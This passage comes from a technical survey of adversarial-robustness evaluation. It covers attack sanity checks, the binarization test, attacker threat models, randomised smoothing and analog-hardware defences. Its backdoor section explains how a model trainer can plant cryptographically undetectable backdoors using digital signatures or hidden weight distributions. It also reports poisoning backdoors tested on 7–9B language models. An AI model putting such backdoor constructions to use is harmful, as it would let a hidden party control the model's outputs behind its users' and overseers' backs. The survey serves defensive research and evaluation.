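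| Deep neural rejection (a detector) | Stopped early, stuck | 75% | 3% |

Some repairs were very small. The original attacks on the two detectors had used the raw gradient instead of its sign, and they got stuck because the gradients were so small. Earlier work had broken most of these defences, but nobody had found the fault in the evaluation of deep neural rejection.

The repaired attack on k-Winners Take All still triggered two of the checks, one for stopping early and one for getting stuck. Both flags were justified, because Tramèr and colleagues' attack had already done better with ten times as many random samples per step.

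The checks also revealed faults in attacks that tune themselves. APGD, the search method in AutoAttack, left the distilled network at 99% accuracy with the cross-entropy loss and at 0% with the DLR loss, which is unaffected by the scale of the logits. Against the detector Turning a Weakness into a Strength, DLR was the weaker loss, leaving 68% accuracy compared with 3% for cross-entropy. DLR also did worse against deep neural rejection, which gives unfamiliar images nearly equal scores for every class, because the loss divides by a difference between scores that was close to zero.

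The checks should not flag sound evaluations, and they flagged nothing in the attacks on an undefended image network, whose accuracy fell to 0%, or an adversarially trained one, which kept 48%. They also flagged nothing for a model that recognises four spoken words or a detector of malicious Android apps. An attack on MalConv, a neural network that detects Windows malware, had three of the six failures that the checks look for. MalConv still caught 26% of the altered programs, but a repaired attack might lower that figure.

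The flag for getting stuck is harder to interpret. Pintor and colleagues tested six recent robust image models with APGD, and the flag appeared for all of them. On five models, the attack failed on two to five images out of ten even with an unlimited budget, and on the sixth it failed on all ten. They called all six evaluations unreliable. But five of the six models came from the RobustBench leaderboard, where most scores barely changed under Pan and colleagues' stronger attack. An attack can evidently get stuck far from the original image and still give a nearly correct score within the usual budget.

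Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which finds known kinds of bug and cannot show that a program has none.

### Planting an adversarial example

The six checks depend on watching a gradient attack as it runs. The binarization test by Zimmermann and colleagues needs only the attack's final result, so it also works for black-box and transfer attacks. It turns the defended network into a two-class model that certainly has an adversarial example:

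1. The evaluator keeps every layer of the network except the last. These layers, the feature extractor, convert an image into a list of numbers called its features.
2. The evaluator takes a test image and makes 999 random variants that use at most 95% of the budget, plus one variant that uses all of it. With a budget of 8, no colour value in the 999 inner variants moves by more than 7.6. In the outer variant, every value moves up or down by exactly 8.
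3. The evaluator trains a new last layer, the readout, on the features of all these images. It must assign the original image and the inner variants to class 0 and the outer variant to class 1. If it cannot separate them perfectly, the evaluator skips this image.
4. The feature extractor and the new readout together form a model that assigns the original image to class 0 and the outer variant to class 1. Because the outer variant is within the budget, it is an adversarial example.
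5. The evaluator runs the defence's original attack on this model, starting from the original image. The attack succeeds if it finds any image within the budget that the model assigns to class 1.

The evaluator repeats this with a new readout for each test image. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and the pass mark is 0.95. The evaluator also rescales the new readout's weights so that its logits cover the same range as the original network's. Otherwise the test might remove the defect that stops the attack, such as the huge logits of a distilled network.

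Zimmermann and colleagues used 512 CIFAR-10 images per defence. All their experiments together took about 2,500 hours on a graphics card.

### Setting the difficulty

A high score means little if even a poor attack would have succeeded. The evaluator therefore also tries random changes, roughly as many as the queries the attack makes to the model, and records how often at least one of them works. If the attack scores 97% and random guessing scores 90%, we learn almost nothing about the attack, whereas a guessing score of 5% would show that the attack can search for changes that work.

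More inner variants make the test harder, because the readout learns to put more of the permitted region in class 0. More outer variants make it easier, because there are more adversarial examples to find. The evaluator can also move the boundary between the classes. Let *s*ᵢₙ be the readout's highest score for an inner variant and *s*ₒᵤₜ its score for the planted example. Any threshold between them separates the two classes, so the evaluator can set it at

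$$t = s_{\text{in}} + \kappa\,(s_{\text{out}} - s_{\text{in}}), \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1$$

Suppose the scores are 2 and 5. With κ = 0.5, every image that scores above 3.5 is adversarial. With κ = 0.999, the value used in the experiments, an image has to score above 4.997, almost as high as the planted example.

For one defence, this setting separated strong attacks from weak ones. On the original model, PGD left 32.32% accuracy, APGD 8.16% and FAB, also part of AutoAttack, 0.71%. PGD, APGD and random guessing all succeeded less often on the test model as Zimmermann and colleagues moved the threshold towards the planted example, but FAB still succeeded every time.

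A test can also be too hard. The planted example may be harder to find than the real defence's adversarial examples, in which case even a good attack fails. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest setting and making the test easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. To pass, the attack must reach that success rate in some setting and also score well above random guessing there. Without the comparison to random guessing, an evaluator could make any attack pass by making the test easy enough.

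### Two tests for a detector

If the defence includes a detector, the evaluator redraws the outer variant until the detector accepts it, so that the planted example fools the classifier and escapes detection. However, the detector was tuned for the original task and may reject very few images in the new one, so an attack that ignores the detector could pass the test.

Zimmermann and colleagues therefore added an inverted test, in which the detector flags the planted example and the attack has to find an image that gets flagged. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one of the two tests by luck but is unlikely to pass both.

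### Thirteen published evaluations

The original evaluations of eleven of thirteen published defences failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two.

One of these two was a training method with a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%. Its original attack scored 0.04, meaning that it found neither the planted adversarial example nor any other on 96% of the images. It failed because the evaluation code let the model change while the attack ran. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs using stored averages, and the code did not keep those averages fixed. Once the attackers froze them and increased the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the score rose to 1.0 and the defence's accuracy fell to 1% or less.

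The other defence was a detector called ML-LOO, with a reported robust accuracy of 99%. Its inventors had attacked the classifier and ignored the detector, and their attack scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote an attack that fools the classifier while imitating the features of an ordinary image. It scored 0.99 and reduced accuracy to below 12%. In both cases, the low score led to the discovery of the fault.

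Two flawed evaluations passed the binarization test. One was of EMPIR, an ensemble of networks that store numbers at different levels of precision. The attack was sound, but the evaluators had set it to move each image away from the model's predicted label instead of the true label. If the model mistook a cat for a dog, the attack pushed the image away from "dog" and sometimes corrected the mistake. The test cannot reveal this error because its two-class model always classifies the original image correctly, so the predicted and true labels are the same. Zimmermann and colleagues compare the error to a bug that programmers miss when they test a component separately from the program that uses it.

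The other flawed evaluation, of a form of adversarial training called feature scattering, passed because the test was too easy. Random guessing succeeded on more than 75% of the images even with 9,999 inner variants. A careful reader would have seen from this baseline that the high score was not reliable.

In four other cases, an improved attack broke the defence but still failed the test. These defences are still broken, because an adversarial example is valid however poor the attack that found it. The failed tests suggest that a better attack could reduce the defences' accuracy further. The researchers who devised one of the four attacks, on Mixup Inference, had already said this about their attack.

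All thirteen defences were much weaker than their inventors had reported. The results therefore show that the test catches many weak attacks, but they don't show how often it would reject a good attack on a robust model.

### Why a pass is not enough

An attack that fails a well-adjusted test will probably overstate a defence's robustness, and one that passes still may. The passing attack has found adversarial examples in a model with a new last layer and only two classes, and those in the real defence may be harder to reach. For example, the two-class model has only one wrong class, so an attack cannot choose a poor target. The attack described by Tramèr and colleagues in 2020, which wasted its budget on every class's detector at once, might have passed for this reason. Some attacks cannot run on the two-class model without changes, such as those using the DLR loss, which needs a third-largest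 logit when the model has only two.

The standard version of the test also assumes a linear readout, a last layer that computes weighted sums of the features. Zimmermann and colleagues adapted the test to an ensemble by training a group of two-class readouts. For a defence that assigns each class a fixed point in feature space, they used two of the points, one for the inner variants and one for the planted example. A nearest-neighbour classifier would need a similar change. Zimmermann and colleagues expect the test to be harder or even impossible to adapt to classifiers that use a generative model to estimate how likely an image is under each class. They advise inventors of unusual defences to design their own tests.

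Randomness undermines the guarantee that an adversarial example exists. If an image's features change each time the model runs, the planted example may belong to class 1 on one run and class 0 on the next. Zimmermann and colleagues had to skip a few images for Mixup Inference, which they attributed to its randomness. The problem is worse when the threshold is close to the planted example. In the example above, the planted image scores 5 and the threshold is 4.997. If random noise typically shifts the score by 0.1, the image counts as adversarial only about half the time.

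Physical noise in an analog chip would have the same effect, and the evaluator could not switch it off. To adapt the test to such a defence, the evaluator would have to measure each image's features many times, leave a wider margin around the threshold and plant an example that succeeds on nearly every run. The evaluator would then need to compare the score with how often the planted example succeeds.

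### Tests of attacks in 2025 and 2026

These tests have not replaced the older checks. *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) presents a defence for networks whose units communicate in brief pulses, and checks it against the 2018 warning signs. Parametric Noise Injection had passed the same kind of check. *DRIFT* (2025), a defence that filters images, tests the gradients more directly by comparing the slope they predict with the slope measured by moving the image slightly in random directions. It finds only small differences, which shows that the gradients are accurate close to the image, but not that the attack has a suitable loss or enough steps.

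The binarization test seems to have had limited use. In April 2025 its official repository, by Zimmermann and colleagues, had 18 stars on GitHub, which users give to projects that interest them. CleverHans, one of the libraries with the PGD bug, had 5,600 in 2022. But stars are a poor measure of use, and researchers can write their own version of the test. The 2024 re-evaluation of "Ensemble everything everywhere" did apply it.

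Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, warns against inferring a model's robustness from how an attack progresses. In a small study with pictures of clothing, adversarially trained models with very different robust accuracy had similar loss curves and similarly steady gradient directions. The number of attack steps before the first wrong answer separated the models better. Measurements like those of Pintor and colleagues can therefore help find faults in an attack, but they do not measure a model's robustness.

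Other work ranks attacks against one another. *AttackBench* (2024) runs them all with the same limit on computation. For each model, it records the lowest accuracy that any attack reaches at each perturbation budget, then scores every attack by how close it comes to that curve. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, report results for 102 attacks on nine networks. They found that on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss, so the name of an attack in a paper is a poor guide to its strength. An attack that does well on these nine networks may still fail against a new kind of defence.

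In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) also plant known cases, but they do so before training and use them to judge the defence. They give false labels to a small share of the training images, choosing ones likely to lie near a boundary between classes. If the trained model has learned an image's false label, they attack the image to make the model predict the true one. With 1% of the images relabelled, PGD against an adversarially trained network succeeded on 36.82% of ordinary images and 91.10% of planted ones.

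The ordinary figure may be right despite the gap, because Jung and Szyller chose images that should be easy to change, and restoring a true label is probably easier than forcing a false one. Their method also does not test the attack, because a planted image may have no adversarial example within the budget.

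## 2022 onwards: attackers who know more, or less, than the tests assume

Researchers usually test defences with white-box attacks, which assume that nobody can know more about a model than its parameters and how it works. In 2022, theoretical computer scientists showed that the company that trains a model can know more than this, and can plant a weakness that no efficient test will find. That year, other researchers argued that the white-box assumption is already too strict, because real attackers rarely know much about the model.

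### What an attacker may know

An attacker's knowledge can range from almost nothing to more than any tester has:

| What the attacker has | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| No idea that there is a defence | Run attacks made for undefended models |
| Training data, but no access to the model | Train a substitute network and transfer attacks from it |
| The model's final answers | Search along the boundary between classes, or train a substitute on the answers |
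| The model's confidence values | Estimate slopes from small changes to the input |
| The defence's design and all its parameters | Compute gradients and build an attack for the defence |
| The random numbers the defence will draw as well | Attack it as if it were an ordinary deterministic network |
| A secret planted during training | Change the model's answer at will |

Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. Carlini and Wagner had included one in their study of ten detectors solely to show that some detectors failed even against that attacker. They later regretted not making this explicit, and asked others not to cite the study to justify such tests.

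Training data matters most to attackers who lack the parameters and have to build a substitute model. It adds little for a white-box attacker, because the parameters already determine the model's output for every input. Knowing the random numbers a defence uses can help even a white-box attacker, as it did against the generative defence that Tramèr and colleagues attacked.

### Which secrets a defender may keep

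Kerckhoffs' principle lets a defender keep a small secret, such as a key, even in white-box testing. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can easily replace the secret if it leaks, and that an attacker cannot learn anything about it by querying the system.

Random choices that a defence makes afresh for each input meet both conditions. The attacker knows the distribution and can average over it, but learns nothing about the next choice from past ones. This holds only if the choices are unpredictable. An attacker who knows the seed from which the software generates them can compute them in advance.

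If a defender adds a secret, fixed random vector to the network's output, an attacker who knows the network can recover the vector with a single query. Suppose the attacker calculates that the network should give three classes the scores 5.0, 3.0 and 1.0, and the defended model returns 5.4, 2.9 and 1.2. Subtracting the first set of scores from the second gives the hidden vector, (0.4, −0.1, 0.2). The defender could easily choose a new vector, but the attacker could recover it just as quickly.

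A model's parameters make a poor secret. Replacing them means training another model, and an attacker can often learn enough from the model's outputs to train a useful substitute. A defence that works only while its parameters stay hidden may still be useful, but the defender has to worry more about leaks than someone whose secret is an easily replaced key.

### A weakness that only the trainer can use

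In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) give the example of a bank that pays a company to train a loan-approval model. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can slightly alter any application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it. The company can then sell this service to applicants.

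A hidden mechanism like this is a backdoor. Let *h* be the classifier that honest training would produce, which outputs 1 or −1. The dishonest company produces a different classifier *h̃* and a key. Given any input *x*, the company can use the key to compute a nearby input *x′* for which *h̃(x′)* = −*h̃(x)*. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell *h̃* from *h*. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the model's size.

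One construction works with any model and uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but not produce one. For a CIFAR-10 image, with its 3,072 colour values, the backdoor could work as follows:

1. The company treats the lowest bit of 512 colour values as a slot for a signature, and everything else in the image as the message.
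2. It adds a routine to the model that checks whether the slot holds a valid signature of the message. The routine contains only the public key.
3. An ordinary image has a negligible chance of passing the check, so the model answers as usual.
4. To change the answer, the company signs the message with its secret key and writes the signature into the slot. The routine accepts it and overrides the classifier.

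No colour value changes by more than 1, although standard tests let attackers change each by up to 8. Anyone without the secret key would have to forge a signature to trigger the routine. Goldwasser and colleagues rule this out by assuming only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them.

Suppose the original network has 70% accuracy under AutoAttack. The backdoored network also has 70%, because no efficient attack can find an input on which the two networks differ. Extra steps, larger budgets and black-box attacks also give the same results on both. Yet the backdoored network's true robust accuracy is 0%, since every image has an adversarial example within the budget.

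The construction does not hide the checking routine, so an inspector who reads the model's code may notice it. But they still cannot find an input that triggers it, and seeing examples of altered inputs does not help them make new ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a backdoor that inspectors cannot detect even with all the weights and training data. It applies to a simple kind of network with one hidden layer:

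$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

Here ⟨*gᵢ*, *x*⟩ is a weighted sum of the inputs. Honest training draws the weights *gᵢ* and the offsets *bᵢ* at random, and learns only the final weights *wᵢ*. The dishonest company runs the same algorithm on the same data, but draws the *gᵢ* from a distribution with a hidden pattern, so that adding the key to any input shifts the contents of every cosine by about half a period. Since cos(2π(*t* + ½)) = −cos(2π*t*), every term changes sign and the answer flips.

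Telling these weights from honestly trained ones is as hard as solving certain lattice problems, which also underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Anyone who sees an input before and after the alteration can get this backdoor's key by subtracting one from the other, which doesn't work against the signature version.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The weight-hiding construction is a proof of concept. Practitioners normally go on to train all the layers of a network, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor would survive that training. Work on larger networks continues. For example, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) aims to extend cryptographic undetectability to modern networks.

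The bank cannot damage the signature version of the backdoor by retraining the model a little. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can rewrite a network so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged, while keeping its answers the same and its size similar.

The bank could also demand a cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed training algorithm. The bank would have to supply the random numbers too, or generate them jointly with other parties, because the company can hide a backdoor in those numbers alone. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and the proof is much less useful if the bank hired the company for its expertise and has no agreed algorithm to check.

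Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, showed that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. They adapted an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits), but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. Someone who wants 20 + 30 can avoid asking for it directly:

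1. Pick a random number, say 47.
2. Ask the program for 20 + 47, which is 67, and for 30 − 47, which is 83 modulo 100.
3. Ask for 67 + 83, which is 50 modulo 100.

The three calls are all right about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. An attacker who has corrupted the program's answer to 20 + 30 gains nothing, because the user almost never asks that question.

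The user combines a machine-learning model's predictions at several random points, each of which looks like a typical input. Most of these predictions are correct because the model has good average accuracy. The method needs no access to the weights and does not assume that the company trained the model honestly.

The method requires the true labels to follow a suitable pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues proved results for labels close to linear functions, polynomials and a class that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody has shown that the categories of photographs follow such a pattern, so the method offers no protection yet for the image classifiers in most robustness tests. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models.

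Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studied how to work out the rule that triggers a backdoor, rather than how to detect that a model has one. The proof covers poisoning attacks, in which the attacker adds examples with chosen labels to the training data so that the model learns which inputs should trigger the backdoor. The attacker can install a rule this way only if the training procedure can learn it from those examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples can then run the same procedure and learn it too.

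Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together with the easy rule, but both stayed at chance with the hard one. The proof does not cover attackers who tamper with the random numbers or write the weights directly, which is how the 2022 constructions work. It also assumes that the defender has a representative sample of triggering inputs, which a careful attacker would try to make scarce.

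### Attackers without gradients

Most real attackers know far less than a white-box tester. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI systems, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then looked at a deep-learning phishing detector that a security company was using. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority looked unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the others, the researchers found evasion tricks known for decades.

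The model is also usually only one part of a system. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques, and few messages reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system does not respond immediately, so a spammer gets little of the feedback that a query-based attack needs. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues likewise point out in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice the models belong to larger pipelines.

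Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models to include the attacker's expenses and effort as well as computing time and the number of queries. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. The researchers found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Three gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort.

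They conclude that a defence can be worth having even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case for network intrusion detectors, where outsiders can neither see the model nor query it. It argues that most defences against gradient attacks have large drawbacks in this setting and achieve little. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers attackers who work without gradients, trying random changes to a file and keeping the best one.

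Evidence on real attackers is hard to interpret because an attacker who evades a detector unnoticed leaves no incident to report. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty, and answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

*The Adaptive Arms Race* argues that attackers without access to the model can still use gradients. It describes an attacker who sees only the model's final answers and uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards. The attack program has settings such as its step size, and can disguise its queries by transforming the image, for example by rotating it. It earns rewards for getting closer to the original image and for queries that the defence does not flag. The attacker can compute the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the program's settings, which requires no knowledge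 of the model.

Attacks tuned in this way got past Blacklight, a defence that looks for queries resembling earlier ones. Unlike an earlier attack, they did not need to be told which queries Blacklight had rejected.

Most defences are inadequate even against a weaker attacker. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) tested nine defences against an attacker who has some training data and can query the defence. The attacker uses the defence to label the data, trains a substitute network on those labels, then crafts attacks on the substitute and uses them against the defence. For each defence, they measured the gain in accuracy under attack over an undefended network. If accuracy under attack is 40% without the defence and 60% with it, the gain is 20 percentage points.

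On both datasets, seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 points when the attacker had all the training data. k-Winners Take All, which white-box attackers had already broken, did about as well as no defence or slightly worse.

A defence called Buffer Zones had the largest gain on CIFAR-10, 66.7 points, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 17 points. It uses several classifiers, each with its own secret transformation of the image, and rejects an image if they disagree. The Odds are Odd, the noise-based detector that caught none of Tramèr and colleagues' white-box attack images, gained up to 31.9 points on CIFAR-10. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that detectors hinder this attacker because a rejected image gives it no label to train the substitute on. On pictures of clothing, however, the same detector gained only 2.3 points on average.

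These results support Apruzzese and colleagues up to a point. A defence that fails completely against a white-box attacker can still help against someone who knows less. But designers also have to test against that weaker attacker, even when a defence has survived white-box attacks. They had not done so properly for most of the nine defences.

### Certificates and randomised smoothing

A certificate covers every permitted change to an input, so it holds whatever the attacker knows and however much computing power they have. Exact verification can provide certificates, but it is too slow for large networks. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) showed how to get them for a classifier of any size.

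Their method, randomised smoothing, makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each and runs the classifier on all of them. The smoothed classifier's answer is the class that comes up most often. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let *p_A* be the probability of the most common class and *p_B* that of the runner-up. No change with an ℓ2 distance below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

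can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle.

Suppose σ is 0.5, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "panda" and 10% "gibbon". Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so

$$R = \frac{0.5}{2}\,(1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64$$

In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the pandas from the gibbons. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the panda side, the boundary lies 1.28 standard deviations from the image, a distance of 0.64. An attacker who moves the image 0.3 straight towards the boundary still leaves 75% of the copies on the panda side. At 0.64 the share drops to half, and beyond that the prediction changes to "gibbon". Cohen and colleagues proved that no other classifier with the same two probabilities can fail at a smaller distance, and that nobody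 can certify a larger distance from those probabilities alone.

Within a distance of 0.64, an attacker can change one colour value by 163 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by almost 3. An attacker with the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8 can move the image by an ℓ2 distance of up to 1.74, so this certificate does not cover every change that attacker can make. To certify 1.74 with the same noise, about 99.975% of the copies would have to get the same label.

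### What smoothing costs

Nobody can calculate the two probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates them from samples and uses a cautious lower limit for *p_A*. If the network classifies 900 of 1,000 copies as pandas, the method can certify a distance of about 0.56 with 99.9% confidence. The same proportion of 100,000 copies raises that distance to about 0.63. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 samples per image. On one graphics card, each image took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet's larger photographs.

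Producing an answer without a certificate is much faster, and took 0.15 seconds for an ImageNet photograph with 100 samples. If the vote is too close, the method gives no answer, which happened for 12% of photographs with 100 samples and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by changing an image so that the vote is nearly even and the method often gives no answer.

Noise also makes images harder to recognise. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and with a certificate for the chosen distance. In 2019 the best results on ImageNet were:

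| ℓ2 distance | Noise (σ) | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

The guarantee also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. It applies only to the distance it was proved for. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes other kinds of noise that certify regions of other shapes, as well as negative results about the method.

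Smoothing can disable some backdoors, because the user adds the noise after the company has delivered the model. In the signature example, noise scrambles the lowest bits of the colour values and destroys the signature. But Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a company expecting this can use an error-correcting code, which lets the routine read a damaged signature. The backdoor then needs a larger change to the input, and the user needs more noise to block it, which may make the model useless.

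A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is right. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* gives the example of a tax office that buys a model for spotting fraudulent returns. The company that trains the model could make it give the wrong answer for one person's return and for everything close to that return. Most noisy copies of the return would get the same wrong answer, so smoothing would certify that answer. The model's overall accuracy would hardly change, because almost no other returns fall in that region.

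### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Other methods avoid sampling by limiting how fast a network's scores can change as its input changes. Suppose the right class leads by 0.9, and the network's design keeps that lead from shrinking by more than 2 for each unit of ℓ2 distance. Then no change to the input smaller than 0.45 can alter the answer. *LipNeXt* (2026) applies this approach to networks including some with a billion or more parameters.

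In its comparison of networks trained without extra generated images, the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 distance of 108/255 (about 0.42) is 49.0%, achieved by a 2022 network called AOL. AOL classifies 71.6% of clean images correctly. LipNeXt did better than AOL on clean images and at smaller distances. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, LipNeXt improved on the 12.1% certified accuracy that a 2025 network called BRONet had at the largest distance.

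In April 2026 the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench had 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. That figure is an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy, while AOL's 49.0% is a lower bound that no new attack can reduce. The two figures also cover different sets of changes. An attacker limited to an ℓ2 distance of 0.42 can change a single colour value by 108, which is more than the ℓ∞ budget of 8, but can change all the values equally by only about 2. For changes spread across the whole image, certified networks therefore have lower guaranteed accuracy, even though the changes are about a quarter of the size used in the standard attack test.

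## 2020 to 2026: defenders and attackers with unconventional hardware

Most robustness tests run on digital processors, where repeating a calculation normally gives the same result. Since 2020, researchers have claimed that a defender gains robustness by running a network on an analog, optical or quantum device instead, because attacks computed on a digital copy no longer match the real network. They have also claimed that an attacker with a quantum computer could find adversarial examples that ordinary attacks miss. An evaluator has to include the device in the attack to test the first claim, and compare the quantum computer with the best ordinary attack, rather than with guessing, to test the second.

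### Multiplying with electric currents

Neural networks spend much of their computing time multiplying lists of inputs by tables of weights. A digital processor has to fetch the weights from memory, which costs time and energy. Analog in-memory computing avoids this by multiplying inside the memory. The chip holds each weight as the conductance of a tiny device (how easily current flows through it), and the devices form a grid called a crossbar. The inputs enter as voltages along the rows. Each device passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance, and the currents in each column add up:

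$$I_j = \sum_i V_i\,G_{ij}$$

With voltages of 0.2 and 0.5 and conductances of 3 and 4, the column's current is 2.6. If the real conductances are 3.1 and 3.8, it is 2.52. Such errors have several causes. Wire resistance distorts the currents in a repeatable way. Programming noise is the error in writing the weights to the chip, and it stays the same until the next write. Read noise changes with every calculation, and the conductances drift slowly.

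These differences matter to an attacker because a fixed error only produces a slightly different network with its own gradients, while read noise makes the chip a randomised defence.

### Simulated crossbars

Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*, simulated image classifiers on three crossbar designs. The design with the largest errors lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.44% to 88.34%. It also gave the most protection against an attacker who knew the weights but assumed digital hardware. The table shows accuracy under 30 steps of PGD for this design, with budgets well below the usual 8:

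| Dataset and budget | Digital network | Crossbar, attacker assumes digital hardware | Crossbar, attacker has matching hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 19.64% | 54.98% | 28.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | 0.51% | 17.22% | 1.87% |
| CIFAR-100, 1 | 5.78% | 28.47% | 9.73% |
| ImageNet, 1 | 0.40% | 10.30% | 0.80% |

When the attacker had matching hardware, the crossbar's lead on CIFAR-10 fell from 35.34 points to 9.2 with a budget of 1, and from 16.71 to 1.36 with a budget of 2. Even these smaller leads may be overstated. The attacker ran each image forward through the simulated crossbar but calculated derivatives as if the crossbar were exact, and 30 steps may be too few for this form of BPDA.

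Roy and colleagues also tested stochastic activation pruning, one of the 2018 ICLR defences, against an attacker who did not know about it. It kept 64.26% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attack budget of 1, more than the crossbar did. Attacks built for that defence had reduced its accuracy to 0.1% in other tests, so a high score against an unaware attacker is poor evidence that either defence works.

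Black-box attackers gained even more from access to the hardware. With a budget of 4, the crossbar kept 30.35% accuracy when they trained substitute networks on the outputs of a digital copy, but only 1.27% when they used the crossbar's own outputs. But an attack computed on the wrong type of hardware can be weaker than one that uses no hardware at all. The design with the smallest errors had 17.56% accuracy under an attack that assumed exact arithmetic, and 43.45% under one computed on the design with the largest errors. An evaluator who attacks with a roughly similar chip may therefore overstate robustness.

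Bhattacharjee and Panda (2020), in *Rethinking Non-idealities in Memristive Crossbars for Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, reported robustness gains of 10 to 20 percentage points or more, also in simulation. Under the one-step fast gradient sign attack, the gain did not shrink when they computed the attack on the crossbar model. However, they measured robustness by how far accuracy fell under attack, so a crossbar could appear more robust only because it was less accurate to begin with. For example, if an attack lowers a digital network's accuracy from 90% to 30% and a crossbar's from 80% to 30%, the crossbar's accuracy falls by ten points less.

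Some of their group's later results also fail a sanity test. In *Efficiency-driven Hardware Optimization for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, Bhattacharjee, Moitra and Panda (2021) ran PGD on a model of a 64 by 64 crossbar. Accuracy fell by 67.92 points with a budget of 2 but by only 67.14 points with a budget of 4, so the attack had missed some adversarial examples. They also proposed another hardware defence, which lowers the voltage of some digital memory cells so that the cells make occasional errors. They tested this defence with attacks that left the errors out of the gradient calculation.

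Crossbars might still be useful as an addition to adversarial training. In *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars*, Tao, Roy and colleagues (2021) found that simulated crossbars added 5 to 10 points of accuracy against white-box PGD, but only when the attacker's perturbation budget exceeded the one used in training. Adversarially trained networks lost about twice as much clean accuracy on the crossbars as ordinary networks. All the attacks were designed for digital hardware, so the gain might shrink against attacks that account for the crossbars, as it did for Roy and colleagues.

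### IBM's phase-change chip

Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024), in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, moved from simulations to a real chip, built by IBM. It has 64 cores and room for about 4.2 million weights. Its memory devices use a material whose conductance depends on how much of it has crystallised. The researchers ran a CIFAR-10 classifier on this chip and compared it with four other platforms:

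| Platform | Clean accuracy | Where the researchers computed the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Original network in software | 88.42% | On the same platform |
| Network retrained with simulated weight noise, in software | 87.80% | On the same platform |
| Simulated digital chip with 4-bit weights | 86.56% | On the same platform |
| Software model of the analog chip | 84.85% | On the same platform |
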